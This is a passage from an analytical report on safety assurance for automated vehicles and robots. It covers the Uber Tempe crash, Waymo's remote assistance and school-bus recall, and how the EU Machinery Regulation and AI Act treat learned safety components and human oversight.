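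In September 2020, a prosecutor charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty in July 2023 to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, according to Shepardson's Reuters report, *Backup driver in 2018 Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). If she completes the probation, a court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the *Arizona State Law Journal*.

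Critics objected that only the operator was charged. Streetsblog's *Human Driver of ‘Driverless’ Car Charged in 2018 Ped Death* (2020) reports that street safety advocates also blamed the employer, the carmaker and the designers of the road. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, accuses the NTSB of contradicting itself by stressing how badly people supervise self-driving cars and then naming a supervisor as the cause.

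The NTSB's position is more consistent than that criticism suggests. Its probable cause finding concerns what would have prevented this crash, and an operator watching the road probably would have prevented it. But its estimate of two to four seconds is for an attentive driver, and Visual Expert points out that people supervising self-driving cars perform much worse than people who are driving. The estimate may therefore overstate what Uber could have expected even from an operator who followed the rules.

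The law journal article asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The operator would have had more than an instant if she had been watching the road, so the question is more relevant to Uber's one-second delay than to her whole task. The article classifies the car as Level 3 on the industry's scale of automation, where a person must be ready to take over when the car prompts them. The NTSB considers it a prototype for Level 4, where the car needs no such help within its permitted area. During testing, however, Uber required the operator to monitor the car constantly, as drivers must with Level 2 driver assistance, but the car handled the whole drive and gave her little to do.

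The operator's conduct could justify a penalty without making Uber's design acceptable. The design matters more for safety assurance, because a replacement operator would have had the same task, the same lack of checks and a car that still discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions.

### What changed afterwards

Uber stopped its road tests the day after the crash and resumed them in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph. It addressed both the software and the supervision:

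| Before the crash | After testing resumed |
|---|---|
| A new classification erased an object's earlier positions | The software keeps them |
| No expectation that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks | Crossing there is a possible goal |
| One-second delay in emergencies | No delay, and hard braking even if it only reduces the severity of a crash |
| Volvo's emergency braking off | Volvo's emergency braking on, with new radar frequencies for Uber's system |
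| One operator | Two operators, with the driver free of recording duties |
| Occasional review of recordings | A chime after several seconds of looking away, and a report to the supervisor |
| Up to 10 hours of driving | Up to 4 hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after 2 |

In Uber's own simulation of the crash, its revised software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. The result is encouraging, but the simulation tested the software on a case its developers already knew about. The new camera system can detect where operators are looking, but an operator can look at the road without paying attention.

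Pennsylvania published testing guidance a few months after the crash. The state asked companies testing above 25 mph to use two operators or give a single operator extra training. By late 2019, all the companies testing there used two operators. California already required companies to report how often their systems disengaged or operators took over. The NTSB notes a criticism that this requirement can reward a company for making its system disengage less readily, which lowers the reported number but may increase the risk.

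The same problem arises in cars sold to the public, where the driver is not a professional and has no employer checking on them. The NTSB had already identified inattention and over-reliance as causes of two crashes, in Florida in 2016 and California in 2018, in which drivers were using Level 2 systems. It had asked six manufacturers to improve how their systems detect whether drivers are engaged. The EU's AI Act also addresses over-reliance. By October 2025, 65 deaths and hundreds of nonfatal incidents had been reported involving versions of Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Drivers' lack of engagement was one of several causes. Without a rate per mile, these counts can't show whether supervision has improved, but they show that serious crashes still happen when safety depends on the driver's attention.

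Other companies, including Waymo, have stopped relying on a person in the driver's seat. Waymo's driverless cars can send requests for advice to staff elsewhere.

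## Remote assistance for driverless cars: Waymo

Waymo, the self-driving unit of Google's parent company Alphabet, carries paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Uber required its operator in Tempe to watch the road continuously, but Waymo doesn't require this of anyone. When a car's software is uncertain what to do, it sends a request to staff in offices elsewhere, who have to answer quickly and correctly.

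Much of the public information about this work comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026. Nearly all the letters distinguish advising a vehicle from driving it. For example, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares the remote staff of the truck company Aurora with the dispatchers who advise human drivers. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, wrote the company's reply, dated 17 February.

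### How a car gets advice

When a Waymo car encounters an ambiguous situation, it sends a request for help, which software assigns to a human agent certified for that type of question. The tasks range in difficulty from checking whether a car is empty to suggesting a path around an obstacle. The car stays in control while it waits. McNamara writes that the car resolves the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers, and that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average.

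The car can also reject the advice. McNamara cites a video in which an agent suggests a route and the car holds back because a cyclist is about to cross it.

Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time, for a fleet of more than 3,000 cars. Roughly half of its agents work in Arizona and Michigan and the other half in two cities in the Philippines. A more experienced team, based entirely in the United States, handles collisions and talks to the police. A signal typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between a car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds if the centre is abroad. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over.

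The closest Waymo comes to remote driving is a tool for moving a car that has stopped in a lane next to the shoulder of a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is out of the lane. At the time of the letter, agents had used the tool only in training.

Agents must pass a test for each type of request and retrain every six months. Waymo measures how often they are right and how long they take. An agent who makes a mistake must retrain before returning to live work. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed an industry best-practice guide.

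However, Waymo keeps the number of requests per mile secret, along with its records of incidents involving remote staff. McNamara argues that the number of requests does not matter for judging how well the cars perform, because the cars resolve most of them unaided. This is a fair point about the cars' driving ability, but a safety case for the cars and remote agents together would still need to show how many requests agents have to answer, how often their answers are wrong and how long a car may have to wait.

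### How many agents a fleet needs

The average number of busy agents is the rate at which requests arrive multiplied by the time each one takes. Suppose 3,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes an agent 30 seconds. The number of busy agents is then

$$\frac{3000 \times 30\ \text{s}}{3600\ \text{s}} = 25.$$

Only the fleet size in this example is real. The table uses 3,000 cars, but the fleet has grown since the letter. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026) put it at nearly 3,800 cars that spring, which would raise the result to 32.

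| Situation | Requests per hour | Time per answer | Agents busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hour | 3,000 | 30 s | 25 |
| Harder questions | 3,000 | 60 s | 50 |
| Three times as many requests | 9,000 | 30 s | 75 |
| Ten times as many requests | 30,000 | 30 s | 250 |

Seventy agents could handle the first two situations but would fall behind in the third. The real limit is probably lower, because requests arrive unevenly and not every agent is certified for every type of request.

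In the tenfold surge, each car would need help after every six minutes of driving. If every car stopped until it got an answer, the queue would eventually level off, because a waiting car sends no new requests. Seventy agents can answer 140 requests a minute, so each of the 3,000 cars would get an answer about once every 21 minutes. It would drive for six of those minutes and wait for about 15, so around 2,100 cars would be stopped at any moment.

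Waymo's cars don't always wait, so this is a pessimistic case, but it shows why average demand is a poor basis for staffing. If cars run into problems independently, their requests are spread out over the day, but a single event that causes hundreds of cars to request help at once can overwhelm a team that normally has plenty of spare capacity.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, according to SFCTA (2026), the county's transportation authority. Traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's cars are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request an agent's confirmation before proceeding. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in these requests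 created a backlog, and that the resulting delays added to congestion.

SFCTA counts more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* describes nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes, which city officials counted from Waymo's data. It is probably more accurate to count stoppages than robotaxis, since one car can stall several times. If all the stoppages happened at dark signals, there was about one for every four or five dark signals that the cars crossed.

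People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. At a hearing in March, a city supervisor showed video of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo's cars. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's emergency department called the company's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 53 minutes on hold in at least one case.

These events resemble the tenfold surge in the example, but Waymo's account gives neither the number of requests nor the waiting times, so the size of the surge is unclear. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the problem an "operational management failure". This distinction matters little for a safety case, because staffing is part of the design when a car that stops and asks for help relies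 on someone being free to answer.

Some stopped robotaxis also blocked others, according to an analysis for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. Clearing such a jam may require moving the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if agents deal with each car separately. The load calculation does not account for this.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This should reduce requests for confirmation when they would otherwise peak. But Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution, so it now needs evidence that the cars are safe without them. The 7,000 crossings could provide some evidence if Waymo reported conflicts with other traffic separately for assisted and unassisted crossings.

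### School buses and the December 2025 recall

A late answer from a remote assistant usually just keeps the car stopped, but a wrong one can set it moving. One such wrong answer came up in a federal investigation into Waymo's cars passing stopped school buses. The investigation had begun with a software problem.

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street and turned left around the front of such a bus, near children who were getting off. NHTSA, the federal vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation in October. In December it sent Waymo a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The first was about the part remote assistance plays in deciding whether a car may pass a stopped bus.

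NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation of the fault. Waymo had programmed its cars to avoid holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on. The rule about priority vehicles had not caused this before, so a change to one part of the software had made another part unsafe. Retraining a robot's policy carries the same risk.

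Waymo installed a software fix between 5 and 17 November and filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles on 10 December. It knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars now performed better than human drivers around school buses.

The school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. In a letter, Austin ISD listed 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. Those five cases are weak evidence that the correction failed, because Waymo was still installing it until 17 November. But the district's count reached 24 by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo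 driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*. The district repeatedly asked Waymo to stop operating when children were using the buses.

### The agent who answered "No"

The clearest account of a mistake by a remote agent is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out, but three other vehicles drove past it.

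The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth vehicle passed the bus, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car passed the bus while the bus's stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it followed. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's account is preliminary and the agency had not yet determined the cause, although the trade magazine School Bus Fleet ran the headline *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026).

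The car behaved correctly until the answer arrived. It stopped, detected its uncertainty and sent a relevant question to remote assistance. KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the helper's answer is accurate, and this case shows what can happen on a real road when it isn't.

The car's ability to reject advice did not prevent the mistake. This safeguard can work when advice conflicts with something the car has detected, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. But when the car requests help to determine whether a bus's signals are active, its own detection may be too uncertain to justify rejecting the answer.

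Even a very accurate team will make such mistakes. If agents correctly answered 99.9% of the 3,000 requests an hour in the load example, they would give three wrong answers an hour. Most would probably do no harm. For the few questions where a wrong answer could be dangerous, Waymo could require two agents to agree before the car moves. This would double the workload for those questions, and it would help less if both agents misread the same unclear image in the same way.

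Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports another case on 25 March. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix stopped its* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006, which covers 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November. A recall query examines whether a recall solved the problem, and NHTSA opened this one because most of the reported incidents had happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the correction was fully installed.

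Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, and only recorded violations lead to citations. A better measure would be the share of encounters with stopped buses in which a car drove on. In December 2025, NHTSA asked, among other things, how often each car had encountered a stopped bus.

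Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, as five other vehicles did on 12 January. However, the August release put the same fault into more than 3,000 cars, whereas a human driver's bad habit affects only the car they are driving.

### Crash statistics

Waymo's main evidence of safety is its crash record. McNamara writes that over the first 127 million miles without a driver, its cars were involved in 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers in the same areas. This figure is the company's own, and the TÜV SÜD audit that he describes in his letter does not confirm it, because the audit was of remote assistance.

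Comparing Waymo's crash count with that of human drivers requires estimating how many crashes humans would have had over the same miles. The result depends on whether the human figures come from similar roads and times of day, and on how many human crashes go unreported. Waymo sends its crash reports to NHTSA and doesn't ask the agency to keep the descriptions confidential, so outsiders can check individual cases.

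The mileage is also too small to support firm conclusions about deaths. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year, over roughly 3.3 trillion miles of driving. At that rate, 127 million miles would lead to between one and two deaths on average. A fleet no safer than average would have about a one-in-five chance of no deaths over that distance.

In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 mph braked but hit a pupil near a primary school in Santa Monica, California. The child reported minor injuries, according to the NTSB. An agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later gave the car directions to the kerb. Waymo told Education Week (2026) that, according to its model, an attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the child at about 14 mph, considerably faster than its own car did. That result depends on assuming the same situation, including the same approach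 speed. NHTSA is investigating whether the car should have been driving differently near a school at that time of day.

The crash record counts in favour of remote assistance, because the cars drove those miles with agents available. If wrong answers had often caused serious crashes, the total should show it. But the record covers only past workloads, and the power cut showed that a workload can change within an hour. The school-bus cases also hardly affect the record, since Waymo reported no collisions from the recalled fault and the wrong answer in January led to none. A safety case based only on crash rates would miss these problems until someone was hurt.

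### Lawmakers' objections

Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines became a political issue on 4 February 2026, when its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, mentioned it at a Senate hearing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Less than two weeks later, the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) published his letter asking the transport secretary to investigate foreign-based staff. Senator Edward J. Markey ran his own investigation, and his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), criticises all seven companies it covers for refusing to disclose how often their vehicles get help.

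The report objects that Waymo's foreign agents have longer signal delays than its American ones, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Waymo replies that its agents don't drive, which answers most of the objection. Agents take seconds to answer, so the difference of a tenth of a second between Waymo's centres adds little. A car at 35 mph travels about 1.6 metres in that time. Unusually long delays could matter more, but Waymo gave only medians, which don't show how long those delays are. The objection is stronger against Tesla, whose remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph, and which gave Markey no delay figures.

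Markey also objects that Waymo's agents in the Philippines don't need a US driving licence. Waymo requires them to have a Philippine licence and trains them in local road rules. Local knowledge could help an agent answer a question about a school bus, even if the agent never drives the car. However, the agent who gave the wrong answer in January was in Michigan, so moving every job to the United States would not have prevented that mistake.

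Operations abroad also raise a security concern, because they may fall under foreign data-protection laws. McNamara cites encrypted connections and the car's ability to refuse unsafe guidance. These safeguards should stop an intruder from steering a car into a wall. They would be less effective against an intruder who could answer questions in an agent's place, given the effect of a single wrong answer in Austin.

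### Federal rules and proposals

The federal powers in the school-bus case mostly apply after something has gone wrong. NHTSA can investigate a suspected defect, demand information and examine whether a recall worked. A company that doesn't answer faces penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations. Companies must also report certain crashes under a standing order. The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot impose them. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected its final report to take 12 to 24 months.

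Regulators can also set rules in advance. Zoox, another robotaxi company, operates under a federal exemption that expressly permits remote guidance and sets training and reporting requirements. California has its own training requirements for remote staff. But Markey's report, published in spring 2026, found no industry-wide federal standards for remote assistance.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) then announced a bill that would set reporting requirements and standards for where remote agents work, how long signals may take and what qualifications agents need. The reporting requirements would probably improve safety assurance the most. If companies had to disclose how often agents gave wrong answers and how long cars waited, regulators could judge whether a remote team was large and accurate enough, wherever it was based.

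In July 2026, after stalled Waymo cars again contributed to gridlock in San Francisco on the Fourth of July, Representative Kevin Mullin proposed a different set of federal standards. *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos* (Pho, 2026) reports that they are meant to keep robotaxis from obstructing emergency crews, driving through crime scenes and causing traffic to back up at junctions. Such standards would address the harm a car does by stopping and waiting, which crash statistics and limits on signal delay don't cover.

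## European law: the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

US regulators investigated Waymo after its cars had illegally passed school buses. European product law does more before the sale, when a robot's maker must show that the machine meets safety requirements. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), sets these requirements for most machines with powered moving parts and applies from 20 January 2027. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, covers AI systems generally and has stricter rules for high-risk ones. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the high-risk rules and changed how the two laws interact.

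The Machinery Regulation does not cover road vehicles, military machines or machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. It also excludes household appliances that fall under the EU's rules for electrical or radio equipment, so a home robot that puts bowls in microwaves might be exempt, but a warehouse robot would be covered.

### Which machines need an outside assessor

Most machinery makers assess their own products, with exceptions listed in Annex I of the Regulation. They analyse the risks, apply the essential health and safety requirements in Annex III, compile technical documentation and sign a declaration of conformity.

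For the six categories in Part A of Annex I, the maker must involve a notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national authority. The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* describes these categories as having a higher risk factor. Four are conventional hardware, such as vehicle lifts. The other two involve machine learning:

- Point 5 covers safety components, sold separately, that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" and ensure safety functions.
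- Point 6 covers machines with such a system built in. The notified body then assesses only that system and not the whole machine.

The Regulation defines a safety function much as engineers do, so whether either point applies depends on what the learned component does. A policy that only sorts parcels does not trigger either point, however large or opaque it is, but a learned system that stops the robot arm when someone approaches may.

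Part B of Annex I lists another 19 categories, including circular saws, presses and "protective devices designed to detect the presence of persons". Makers of these products may assess themselves only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Otherwise, they too must involve a notified body. Harmonised standards are European technical standards that give a product a legal presumption of conformity once the EU has published references to them.

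### Control systems and records

Under section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation, neither a hardware fault nor an error in the control system's logic may lead to a hazardous situation. Taken literally, this would rule out any learned person-detector, since every detector sometimes misses someone. But when the state of the art does not let manufacturers meet an objective, the annex requires them to come as close to it as possible.

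The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in the risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, and this also applies while the machine is learning. Machines with self-evolving behaviour or logic that operate with varying levels of autonomy have to meet three further requirements:

- They must not act beyond their defined task and movement space.
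- Their software-based safety systems must record data on safety-related decisions, and the maker must ensure that this data is kept for one year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

A separate log must record interventions and new versions of safety software for five years after each upload. Both records are only for demonstrating conformity when an authority makes a reasoned request.

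The Regulation doesn't specify how detailed the record of decisions must be. A camera-based detector that makes 20 decisions a second, 16 hours a day, 250 days a year, would make 288 million decisions a year. Recording the time, score and result of each at 16 bytes would take less than 5 gigabytes, while storing a 100-kilobyte image for each would take about 29 terabytes. From the scores alone, an investigator could see that the detector had estimated a 4% chance that a person was present, but not whether anyone was there.

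Authorities can also request source code or programming logic if they need it to check compliance. The Regulation defines source code as software in a programming language that people can understand. This definition fits a conventional scanner's program well, but not the weights of a neural network.

Annex III also contains ergonomic rules that bear on supervision. Designers must take account of the principle of avoiding "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", the kind of monitoring Uber's operator in Tempe had to do. Where relevant, self-evolving machines must also communicate to operators what they are going to do and why. A VLA that writes out its reasoning could easily generate such messages, but the tests of stated reasoning by Foutter and colleagues give little assurance that the reasons given would be the real reasons for its actions.

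### Supervisors of mobile robots

Autonomous mobile machinery moves around its working area and performs its own essential safety functions without constant human involvement. It must work inside an enclosed, protected zone or carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment requires it. The control system must perform the safety functions itself even when a person is giving orders remotely.

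Where relevant, the machine must also have a supervisory function that lets a person monitor it remotely without watching all the time. This function must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what the machine is doing, and alert them when a dangerous or unforeseen situation requires intervention. It must allow the supervisor only to stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while they can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active.

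These powers are much narrower than those of Waymo's remote agents. A supervisor with only these powers could not tell a machine that a school bus had no active signals, but could still cause harm by restarting a machine at the wrong moment.

A person who steers a robot remotely, as in the takeovers that ThriftyDAgger requests, would probably count as a driver under the Machinery Regulation. The robot would then have to stop automatically if the driver lost control or if an expected control signal did not arrive in time. It is less clear how the rules apply to a person who answers a robot's question, such as "which box?", because the answer neither steers the robot nor stops it.

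### When a robot's AI is high-risk

Article 6(1) of the AI Act sets two conditions for classifying AI in products as high-risk. The AI system must be a safety component of a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, or be such a product itself, and that product must require a third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus kept both conditions, as the marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

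In the Omnibus, the European Union rewrote the definition of a safety component. A component now fulfils a safety function if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of automation, convenience or efficiency is not a safety component. Any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualifies, so a manufacturer can't avoid the rules just by describing a person-detector as a way to improve efficiency.

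A robot can also be high-risk under the AI Act because of its effect on workers. The Act's Annex III, which is separate from the Machinery Regulation's Annex III, lists sensitive uses of AI, including evaluating employees' performance. A picking robot that rated the people working beside it could fall under that entry even if it posed no physical danger.

### What the Omnibus changed

The Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I. As a result, most of the Act, including Article 14 on human oversight, no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in machinery. Without the Omnibus, makers of machines with high-risk AI would have had to apply the Act's technical requirements alongside the Machinery Regulation.

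The European Commission must instead add requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are rules that the Commission adopts under powers given to it by the Parliament and the Council. Either of them can block a delegated act. The new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on risk management, training data, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy, quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents.

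| Date | What applies | Date before the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Omnibus enters into force | |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive | unchanged |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for listed uses, such as evaluating workers | 2 August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | The AI Act's high-risk rules for AI in products, and the latest date for the new machinery requirements | 2 August 2027 for AI in products |

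EUROGIP is a French organisation concerned with occupational risks. Its *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without eliminating them, and adds that the effect will depend on the content of the delegated acts.

The move could remove the duty in Article 26 of the AI Act that requires a deployer, such as a warehouse company, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Omnibus does not include this article among those that the delegated acts must reflect. The warehouse company would still have general duties under workplace safety law, but those don't deal specifically with the oversight of AI. Much of the NTSB's criticism of Uber concerned how the company staffed the cars and checked on its operators, which a rule about machine design would not fully address.

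From January 2027 until the delegated acts arrive, makers must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements. Harmonised standards on AI under that Regulation are not yet available, according to EUROGIP, so the Omnibus lets makers rely on standards recognised under the AI Act in the meantime. Until harmonised standards appear, the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers to avoid liability by basing risk assessments on current technical standards and also considering the state of science and technology. Under that advice, a maker would probably need to consider published evidence that its type of detector fails when someone moves the camera.

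### Two versions of a warehouse robot

Suppose a company sells a robot arm on a wheeled base. The robot drives between shelves and picks up boxes using a grasping policy learned from demonstrations. The policy was trained before sale and does not change afterwards.

In version A, a certified laser scanner stops the robot when anything enters a zone around it. The scanner contains no machine learning, and its manufacturer has completed the assessment that Part B requires. The robot itself is not in any Annex I category, so the company can assess it without a notified body.

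The grasping policy still has to meet the essential requirements, such as that the robot must not drop or throw a box. If a box could fly beyond the scanner's zone, stopping the robot when someone enters that zone would not be enough. Speed and force limits that the policy can't change would help, as would a gripper that keeps hold of the box when the power fails.

The policy's purpose is automation, but it might still be a safety component under the AI Act if its failure could endanger someone despite the scanner. Either way, it isn't high-risk, because the robot doesn't require a third-party assessment. No outside assessor has to examine the policy, even though it makes nearly all the robot's decisions.

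This is defensible for collisions, because the safety case relies on the scanner, as in the Simplex pattern. It is harder to defend for harms that a scanner can't detect. If the policy stacks a heavy box badly and the box falls on someone an hour later, the only safeguard was the company's own risk assessment.

In version B, the company replaces the scanner with cameras and a neural network that it trained to recognise people. The network performs a safety function. Suppose it misses one approaching person in 10,000. In a warehouse with 50 robots, each approached 200 times a day, that would average one miss a day. Most misses would injure nobody, since the person may step aside or the robot may be heading elsewhere. But even to show with 95% confidence that the rate is no worse than one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 representative test approaches without a miss. Technical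 standards for safety functions generally express such requirements as reliability levels.

How the law treats version B depends on whether the network has "self-evolving behaviour" and whether the company built the detector itself or bought it as a separate safety component.

| Version | Is the detector self-evolving? | Assessment under the Machinery Regulation | High-risk under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|---|
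| A, conventional scanner | no | The company assesses the robot itself | no |
| B, built-in detector | no | The company assesses the robot itself | no |
| B, built-in detector | yes | A notified body assesses the detector | yes |
| B, separately sold detector | no | A notified body assesses the detector, unless harmonised standards fully cover it | unclear |
| B, separately sold detector | yes | A notified body assesses the detector | yes |

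For a separately sold detector, the dispute has less practical effect at present. It would still be a device for detecting people under Part B, and its maker needs a notified body unless suitable harmonised standards are available. Its status under the AI Act is unclear because the Act's test is whether the product "is required" to undergo third-party assessment, which here depends on the available standards. A recital of the Omnibus is based on the assumption that the maker of a product containing high-risk AI may sometimes rely on harmonised standards without a notified body, so the option to self-assess does not by itself rule out high-risk status.

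The rules for a built-in detector depend on whether its network counts as "self-evolving". Part B appears to have no entry for such a detector, because the Regulation defines safety components as products sold independently. If the network isn't self-evolving, no outside assessor has to examine it, it isn't high-risk, and the new requirements due by August 2028 won't cover it. A company could then face less scrutiny for building its own detector than for buying one from a specialist.

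### Is a frozen network self-evolving?

The Machinery Regulation does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, asks whether the term covers only AI that keeps learning after deployment or also networks that adapted their parameters only during training. It suggests that the term covers much more than many technologists assume. Intertek would probably gain business from a broad reading, and manufacturers would save money under a narrow one, so neither side's preference is strong evidence of what the law means.

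The ordinary meaning of the words favours the narrow reading. A frozen network gives the same output for the same input throughout its working life. It did change during training, but engineers ran the training and chose when to stop. Annex III also supports this reading, because it requires the risk assessment to cover hazards that may arise during the machine's life from an "intended evolution" of its behaviour. That phrase would not naturally describe a network that never changes after sale.

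The drafting history supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. The Commission's 2021 proposal defined "artificial intelligence system" (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202*), but the final Regulation does not. Lawmakers may have dropped the definition to cover fewer systems, or just to avoid relying on a definition in the AI Act, which was still under negotiation.

The purpose of Part A favours the broad reading. Under Article 6(7), a category belongs in Part A if it presents a serious inherent risk and, for example, lacks harmonised standards or involves uncertain methods of risk assessment. A learned person-detector has both problems, whether or not it is still learning.

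The narrow reading would also leave the two machine-learning categories nearly empty. According to Intertek, the vast majority of deployed AI systems learn before deployment. A safety system that kept learning in use would conflict with the ban on changes to settings or rules that could lead to a hazard. Lawmakers would have created two of the six strictest categories for products that hardly anyone could lawfully sell. This is perhaps the best argument for the broad reading, but it isn't conclusive, because a system could be allowed to adapt within limits that the maker has shown to be safe.

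Software updates make the distinction harder to apply. If a company retrains the detector every week and sends the new weights to its robots, each version is frozen but the robots' behaviour keeps changing. On the narrow reading this probably isn't self-evolution, because the company makes the changes. But the risk to a worker is the same as if the robot had retrained itself, or greater if nobody tests the new version properly.

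A warehouse that retrained the detector could take on the legal duties of a manufacturer, but only if the change met three conditions. The original maker must not have planned the change, the change must create or increase a risk, and it must require either new guards or protective devices that alter the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength. Retraining that only made the detector miss more people might not meet the third condition.

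The Omnibus amended the Machinery Regulation but did not define the term. It also requires the Commission to issue guidelines by August 2027 on how the AI Act's requirements fit with product law, but only for the laws in Section A, which no longer includes machinery. The Commission could clarify the term in other guidance or change the categories in Annex I by delegated act. Guidance would carry weight with assessors and national authorities, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Regulation with final authority.

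The narrow reading fits the wording better than the broad one but fits the purpose less well. Until someone settles the question, a company with a built-in learned detector takes a considerable risk if it assesses the detector alone, because an authority that adopted the broad reading could have the robots withdrawn from the market. A notified body's assessment would be useful evidence for the safety case on either reading.

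### Human oversight when nobody can react in time

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. As appropriate and proportionate, the people responsible must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output
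- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state

The Omnibus left this article unchanged. It will reach machinery only through the delegated acts, but the Commission has to reflect it there.

At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot covers one metre in about 0.7 seconds. If its learned detector misses a worker who steps out from behind a shelf, even an attentive supervisor will hardly have time to press a stop button.

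Legal scholars have criticised reliance on human oversight more generally. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that oversight can make a faulty system look acceptable and shift responsibility to the overseer. He studied decisions by public authorities, where the overseer often has minutes or days, so his first argument applies even more strongly to a robot that can hit someone within a second.

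In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that the requirement that overseers remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on the system would be hard to enforce. They also argue that the Act pays too little attention to the design and working conditions that cause over-reliance. A warning in the manual could make overseers aware of the tendency without helping them notice, after six uneventful hours, that the system has missed a pedestrian.

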